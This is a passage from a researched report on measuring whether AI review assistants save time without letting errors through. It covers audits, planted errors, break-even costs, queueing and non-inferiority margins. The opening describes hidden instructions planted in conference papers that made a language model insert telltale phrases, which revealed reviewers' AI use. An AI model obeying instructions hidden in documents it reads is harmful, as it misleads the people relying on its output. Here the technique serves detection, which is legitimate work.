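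The correction depends on an accurate measure of use, and other measures gave very different results. Hidden instructions in the papers, which made a language model insert two telltale phrases, revealed AI use in about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. An AI-text detector classified 51.8% of a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as at least partly AI-written, compared with 64.6% for those assigned to the permissive policy. If that 12.8-point gap were the true difference in use, the corrected interval would run from about −0.52 to 0.55, too wide to rule out an important effect. The detector probably understates the difference, since a reviewer can use a model to understand a paper without leaving a trace in the text. But the survey relied on volunteers to answer honestly and excluded people already caught.

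The ICML trial is therefore good evidence that choosing between these two policies hardly affects which papers a conference accepts. It is weaker evidence about language models themselves. It provides little evidence about tools that find errors, because the permissive policy forbade reviewers from asking a language model for a paper's weaknesses.

Tool use is easier to measure when the conference supplies the tool. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, built a language model into its reviewing site for its 2026 experiment. It assigns each of a reviewer's papers to no assistance, open-ended assistance or more structured assistance, and it logs every exchange with the model. The senior reviewers who rate the reviews don't know which condition produced them. Only volunteers take part, and they could still use another model in secret, but the organizers can at least see from the logs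 who used the official one and how.

### Random audits and the rule of three

Once the tool is in everyday use, the office no longer knows which documents are faulty. It can still estimate how many errors escape the whole process through blind audits of a random sample of documents that the tool left unflagged and the reviewers approved. Random, blind audits can also uncover the tool's confident mistakes.

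Suppose 300 audits find no errors. The rule of thumb of 3 ÷ n puts the highest plausible error rate at 1%, and a short calculation shows why. If the true rate is p and the documents are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

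For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

This is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A stricter version described by the University of York uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit for 300 clean audits to about 1.2%.

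A limit of 1% sounds reassuring, but errors were rare to begin with. Suppose the office does 50 audits a month for six months, during which its reviewers catch 240 errors and approve about 5,640 documents, nearly all of them unflagged. If 1% of the approved documents are faulty, 56 errors have escaped:

Recall = 240 ÷ (240 + 56) = 81%

So 300 clean audits are consistent with both near-perfect recall and the 80% that reviewers achieved without the tool. The auditors also miss errors, and if they catch only 80%, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. At 20 minutes each, 50 audits a month take about 17 hours, or 5% of the time the office spent on unaided review.

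Audits measure only how many errors escape with the tool. To estimate how many would escape without it, the office could permanently withhold the tool from a random tenth of its documents, much as ICML moved a tenth of eligible papers to the ban. That tenth would contain only about 60 errors a year, so the comparison could detect a large change in recall but not a four-point change.

### Planted cases in everyday work

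Planting known errors in the ordinary workload produces an estimate of recall sooner. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, described in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The system adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

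Planted cases must not have real consequences. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and blocked them from the official records. They told a radiologist that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits.

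Planting errors can change the behaviour it measures. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. They missed fewer of these when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that had a known target and gave feedback. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that they mostly helped people find similar targets. An office that plants only missing attachments may therefore train its reviewers to look for those, and overestimate how well they find wrong totals.

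Planting errors has a mixed record as a way to improve review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not increase sensitivity beyond what two readers achieved. A low rate of planting is enough for monitoring and disturbs the work less. Five planted errors a month would raise the office's error rate only from 5% to about 5.5%. After a year, the office could use the 60 planted errors to estimate a recall of 80% to within about 10 percentage points.

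### Override rates and records of discovered errors

The *override rate* is the share of the tool's flags or recommendations that reviewers reject. It is a useful early warning because software can record it automatically, but like the agreement rate, it has no single right value. Seven in ten of the office's flags are false alarms, so perfect reviewers would override 70%. If the rate falls to 50%, the tool may be raising fewer false alarms, or reviewers may have started to accept them. An expert check of 50 accepted flags would help show which. The office should also track how often reviewers reject documents the tool left unflagged, because a fall in that rate may mean reviewers have stopped looking for errors the tool misses.

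Errors that surface later provide another check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies that use AI in their own research keep a record of a random selection of the AI's outputs. For each output, the company would note whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI assisted the review, what defects appeared, how severe they were, and whether someone found them during review, after review or after the output went into use. A review office could keep the same record for its documents and add the version of the tool.

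The number of errors in such records depends on how hard people look for them. If the office doubles its audits, it will find more errors even if reviewers miss no more than before, so the record should show whether an audit, a complaint or an appeal revealed each error. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

Recent documents tend to look better than old ones because there has been less time to find their errors. Suppose that by the end of June, 12 errors have been found in January's documents and five in April's. At the end of March, when January's documents were as old as April's are now, only four of their errors had been found. At the same age, April's documents have one more known error than January's.

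## Setting a target that weighs time against missed errors

A trial may show that an assistant saves time but lets more errors through. To decide whether the trade is good, the office has to put minutes and errors on the same scale.

### The break-even error cost

Suppose that assisted review takes the office 14 minutes per document instead of 20, and that reviewers catch 38 of the 50 errors instead of 40. Over 1,000 documents, the office saves 6,000 minutes and misses two more errors. The *break-even error cost* is the cost of one additional missed error at which the time saved stops being worth it:

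Break-even error cost = time saved per case ÷ additional missed errors per case

Break-even error cost = 6 ÷ 0.002 = 3,000 minutes

The tool saves money only if each additional missed error costs the office less than 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of labour does. At $40 an hour, that is $2,000, so the office would lose money if each additional missed error led to a wrong payment of $5,000.

Lijo adapted this measure from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. The measure is unnecessary if a tool saves time without increasing missed errors, because the tool is then better however serious a missed error is. If a tool is slower but catches more errors, the rule reverses, and the tool is justified only if avoiding a missed error is worth more than the break-even figure.

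In the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants with GPT-4 and some guidance finished a task 11.5 minutes faster than those without AI but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100. At those rates, the time saved makes up for the extra errors only if each wrong answer is no worse than losing about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without AI.

Small differences in the number of missed errors change the result a lot. If the office's tool really causes one additional missed error per 1,000 documents, the break-even point is 6,000 minutes per missed error, and if it causes four, it is 1,500. The office should therefore report a range.

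Comparing a tool only with unaided review can hide a better option. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two ways of using AI to reduce the number of mammograms that two people read. One cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that standard screening had found. The other cut it by 37% and missed none. Compared with the second, the first would save only seven more percentage points of workload and would miss one more cancer.

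### How long a reviewer should check

The time saved depends on how carefully reviewers check the tool's output. In October 2026 Lijo, an independent researcher, proposed a model of how long a rational reviewer would spend checking it, but nobody has tested the model on people.

In the model, the tool's output contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, the reviewer takes an average of *κ* minutes to find it (this is unrelated to Cohen's kappa), and the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

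Chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Repairing an error costs less than missing it. The reviewer should keep checking as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute on average, which gives:

Best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ threshold error rate)

Threshold error rate = κ ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of a repair)

Below the threshold error rate, checking isn't worth the time. The formula assumes that each output has at most one important error and that repairs always work. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the tool's error rate, decides in advance how long to check, never raises a false alarm, and minimises total time, including time lost later to missed errors.

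Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600 minutes. The threshold is then 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%.

| Tool's error rate | Best checking time | Outputs with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A better tool saves checking time, but the share of outputs that still contain an error after checking stays the same until the tool is good enough to leave unchecked. Making errors easier to find lowers that share. If exact page links cut the average search from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share falls to 0.42%.

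Now suppose the tool is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong only 1% of the time. The reviewer checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. Including the repairs that no longer happen, this saves about 12 minutes per document. But errors now escape in 8.5% of documents instead of 0.85%, which costs about 46 minutes per document later, so the over-trusting reviewer loses about 34 minutes overall. If the reviewer's estimate of the error rate is *m* times too low, the general formula is:

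Loss per document = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

The formula applies when the reviewer still does some checking. A reviewer who trusts the tool too little, thinking it is ten times worse than it is, loses only seven minutes. Anyone who measured only working time would rank the over-trusting reviewer first.

The exact formulas depend on the assumed search pattern. When Lijo simulated other patterns, the best checking time no longer followed the formula, but over-trust never slowed the work or reduced the number of missed errors.

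Lijo tested parts of the model in the experiment with financial briefs, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The prompt said that checking a figure took three minutes and counted a missed error as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error. The AI reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher, but in 96% of reviews it checked either every figure or none, whereas the model predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate.

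When the prompt understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the AI reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the additional missed errors carried a penalty of 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes. Warning the reviewer that the stated rate was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment supports the prediction that over-trust makes work faster and worse, but not the exact formula. It also gave the reviewer explicit figures for weighing time against missed errors, which people rarely have.

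### Average time and waiting time

Saving time on the average document doesn't guarantee that documents get through the office sooner. In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a few errors that come back for long corrections can hold up everything behind them. If one reviewer handles documents that arrive at random, the average wait before work starts is:

Average wait = (arrivals per minute × average squared handling time) ÷ [2 × (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)]

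Squaring the handling times gives long jobs extra weight. Suppose a document arrives every 40 minutes on average, and unaided review always takes 20 minutes. With the tool, review takes 12 minutes, but one document in 200 later needs 400 more minutes for correction. The average handling time falls from 20 minutes to 14, but the average wait rises from 10 minutes to 19. The average document therefore takes 33 minutes from arrival to completion, instead of 30.

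The result reverses in a very busy office. If a document arrives every 22 minutes, the tool cuts the average wait from 100 minutes to 62 because it gives an almost overloaded reviewer some spare time. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a rational reviewer checks less when the queue is long, since every minute spent on one document delays the others. This result is mathematical and was not observed in real reviewers, but it is a reason to include busy months in a trial.

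### From flags to corrected errors

A flag prevents harm only if the reviewer acts on it. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. The simulated AI tool flags 80% of the errors that are detectable from the case file, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors it flags:

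Share of detectable errors corrected = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

If either rate falls to 60%, the result is 48%. Even with perfect detection, it is only 80%. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6% would get below it:

| Assumption | AI flags only | AI flags, then ordinary checks |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates 80% | 19 | 26 |
| Detection 60% | 17 | 25 |
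| Correction 60% | 17 | 24 |
| Detection 100% | 21 | 27 |
| Correction 100% | 21 | 27 |

In the last column, reviewers checked all the flags first and then searched the unflagged cases. A failed correction did slightly more damage than a missed flag because flagged cases got no second search.

Some errors leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. Changing the assumption about which errors the AI could detect raised the "AI flags only" result from 14 jurisdictions to 27, a larger effect than changing either rate.

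The simulation used real records of payment errors, but the detection and correction rates were assumptions. Chohlas-Wood notes that no one yet knows whether AI can find these errors reliably. The simulation also did not measure wrongful refusals or delays to applicants.

The office can use the same multiplication, but it should add the errors that reviewers find without a flag:

Recall = (share flagged × share of those caught) + (share unflagged × share of those caught)

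Suppose the tool flags 40 of the 50 errors. Reviewers act on 90% of those flags but catch only 20% of the ten unflagged errors, because they barely read unflagged documents. They catch 36 + 2 = 38 errors, as in the break-even example. The office could improve this in several ways:

| Change | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| The tool flags 45 errors instead of 40 | 41.5 |
| Reviewers act on every correct flag | 42 |
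| Reviewers catch 80% of unflagged errors, as they do without the tool | 44 |

The last change catches the most additional errors, but it takes time. If careful reading adds five minutes to each of the 865 unflagged documents, the total increase is 4,325 minutes. The average time per document rises from 14 minutes to 18.3, which is still faster than unaided review, and reviewers catch four more errors than they would without the tool. They catch six more than in the 14-minute process, at about 720 extra minutes per error. If avoiding a missed error is worth between 720 and 3,000 minutes of review time, the 14-minute process is better than unaided review but worse than this slower way of using the tool.

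### One combined score or separate limits

An office that has put a price on missed errors can combine time and errors into a single score:

Net minutes saved = minutes saved − (additional missed errors × cost of each)

If a missed error counts as 600 lost minutes, the original tool scores 6,000 − (2 × 600) = 4,800. A second tool that saves 12,000 minutes but leads reviewers to miss 12 more errors also scores 12,000 − (12 × 600) = 4,800, although its reviewers would catch only 28 of the 50 errors.

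Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, argue for a combined score. In a patent search, one document describing the same invention is enough to reject an application, so finding 95% of such documents would waste time. Under their rule, the reader continues only while the expected value of better information outweighs the time needed to read another document. In one test, the simplest version of the rule required reading an average of 3.4 documents and led to the right decision in 89.1% of cases. A method designed to reach a target recall required reading 2,148 documents and always led to the right decision.

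Fletcher and Stevenson's score was 0.225 for the first method and −1.898 for the second because it subtracted 0.001 points for each document read. With a penalty one hundredth as large, the two methods would have scored almost the same if each had read as many documents as before. A combined score therefore depends heavily on the size of the penalty, which someone has to choose.

An average trade-off between time and missed errors can also hide serious errors. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) notes that an ordinary recall target treats every relevant study as equally valuable, although large, high-quality studies often dominate the conclusions. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing one of two human readers with AI reduced total reading time by 32.1% and increased the number of cancers found.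 But the AI-assisted arrangement missed 40 cancers that two people had found, 35 of them high-risk. A hospital would want to know about those 35 even though the total improved, but they don't show that AI misses high-risk cancers more often than other cancers.

The alternative is to set separate limits and require the tool to meet all of them. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this for product changes. The company releases a change only if at least one measure of success improves and no protected measure gets worse by more than a set amount. It also checks for signs of harm and for faults in the experiment.

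Each extra limit gives a good tool another chance to fail by bad luck. If a tool should pass six independent tests and each test has 80% power, it will pass all six only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable risk of wrongly failing a good tool among the tests. To keep the total risk at 20%, each of the six tests needs about 97% power, which requires more documents. The tests don't need a stricter significance level, because a bad tool would have to pass all of them to be approved.

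The two approaches work well together. Evaluators can use separate limits to rule out tools that cause unacceptable harm, then use a combined score to choose among the rest.

### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

Limiting lost recall requires a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss the office will accept. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to choose one for drug trials. For example, the heart-attack drug streptokinase reduced deaths by at least 2.1 percentage points. The FDA required a newer drug, reteplase, to keep at least half that benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points.

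No formula suits every case. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on margins requires a justification specific to each clinical context. But the office can use the break-even calculation as a starting point:

Break-even loss of recall = time saved per document ÷ (error rate × cost of a missed error)

Break-even loss of recall = 6 ÷ (0.05 × 600) = 20 percentage points

At a loss of 20 points, the missed errors would cancel out all the time saved. The office might accept half that loss and set a margin of 10 points. It has to choose the margin before the trial, based on the time it expects to save.

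As in the Swedish mammography trial, the whole confidence interval must lie below the margin. If the observed loss is four points, from 80% to 76%, the tool fails with 251 faulty documents in each group, because the interval reaches 11.2 points, but passes with 461, because the interval reaches only 9.3. If the true loss were zero, 251 documents per group would give 80% power and 461 would give the 97% needed for six tests. At 50 errors a month, collecting 922 faulty documents would take about 18 months, even before allowing for similarities between decisions by the same reviewer.

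The FDA warns that careless work can help a treatment pass this kind of trial, because anything that blurs the difference between the groups also hides harm. In the office, this could happen if reviewers in the unaided group secretly used the tool, or if auditors overlooked many errors in both groups.

### How people game an error rate

Even a well-chosen target can fail once money depends on it. Before the new SNAP rules, the federal government paid bonuses to states with low or improving payment error rates, and the states calculated those rates by checking a sample of their own decisions.

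According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, the Virginia agency hired a consultant to lower its error rate. The consultant trained staff to "use whatever means necessary" to find that a decision was correct and, if they couldn't, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. For three years, Virginia won bonuses it had not earned.

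The U.S. Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* describes subtler methods that Wisconsin admitted using. Its staff gave cases with errors extra scrutiny in the hope of overturning the finding, asked people leading questions, and discouraged them from cooperating so that the state could drop their cases. When the Justice Department published *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million*, the government had settled with eight state agencies and the consultant and recovered more than $67 million.

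An office or supplier could do the same with a review assistant, for example by asking for a second opinion only on errors that count against the tool. Every finding should go through the same checks, whether it counts for or against the tool.

### A complete target for the office

All the thresholds in this table are invented illustrations. They assume that an ordinary missed error costs 600 minutes.

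| Part of the target | Illustrative requirement | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Ordinary documents with the usual 5% error rate, read by all regular reviewers | Drop difficult files | Choose the sample before review and count dropped files as failures |
| Comparison | The same reviewers without the tool, with documents assigned at random | Rush the unaided reviews | Keep normal deadlines and investigate if unaided recall is far from 80% |
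| Main measure | At least 2 net minutes saved per document | Delay corrections until the study ends | Include corrections from the next six months |
| Recall | A loss of less than 10 percentage points | Plant easy errors | Match the natural mix of errors |
| Serious errors | At least 95 of 100 planted serious errors caught | Reclassify serious errors as minor | Grade severity before review |
| Wrong rejections | At most 30 per 950 sound documents | Label doubtful documents "unclear" | Count unresolved documents as rejected |
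| Over-reliance | Reviewers follow at most 25% of wrong advice where they would have been right alone, counting false and missing flags separately | Tell reviewers to reject most advice | Also require them to accept at least 80% of right advice that contradicts their first answer |
| Hidden doubt | At most 10% of doubtful cases shown without a warning | Put a warning on everything | Limit the number of warnings |

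The whole confidence interval, not just the average, should meet both the recall limit and the target for the main measure. The limit on serious errors is less strict than it appears, because a reviewer who catches 95 of 100 could still have a true miss rate of about 11%. An office that can't accept this needs a stricter limit or more planted errors.

The Swedish mammography trial is a good example of reporting severity separately. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without it. They also counted 38 tumours larger than about two centimetres with AI and 48 without it. These differences were only descriptive, but there was no sign that the AI group had fewer missed cancers overall but more of the dangerous ones.

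The office should also list subgroups in advance, such as invoices, contracts, poor scans and new reviewers. Otherwise, a supplier could combine a weak subgroup with a strong one or report only those where the tool did well. With 50 faulty documents per subgroup in each condition, the difference in recall has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so a bad result in a small subgroup should lead to more testing rather than automatic failure.

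After the tool passes its test, the office needs a rule for when to suspend or retest it. The office could suspend the tool if it wrongly approves a document and a serious error in that document causes harm. It could retest the tool after any change to the model, prompt or display. The rule should cover every update, because a supplier could otherwise avoid a retest by calling a major update "minor". Each retest could start with labelled cases that the supplier has never seen, and the office could repeat the human trial if the results change.

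Results on planted errors can also trigger a retest. If the office plants five errors a month, it might retest whenever reviewers catch fewer than 10 of the 15 in a quarter. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 6% of quarters if reviewers' true recall is still 80%, and would detect a fall to 60% in about 60% of quarters. Warning reviewers about the planted errors could defeat the check, so only the person running the test should know which errors are planted.

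The 14-minute process saves 4.8 net minutes per document, so it has a good chance of meeting the main measure. It can also meet the recall limit if the trial is large enough, but it fails the limit on over-reliance. Without the tool, reviewers would catch eight of the ten errors that it doesn't flag, and with the tool they catch two. The missing flags therefore cause them to miss at least six of the eight, or 75%. Reading unflagged documents more carefully would reduce the estimated net saving to 4.1 minutes but could bring over-reliance within the limit. The office would need to test that process in a new trial, because reviewers may not read unflagged documents as carefully as the calculation assumes.
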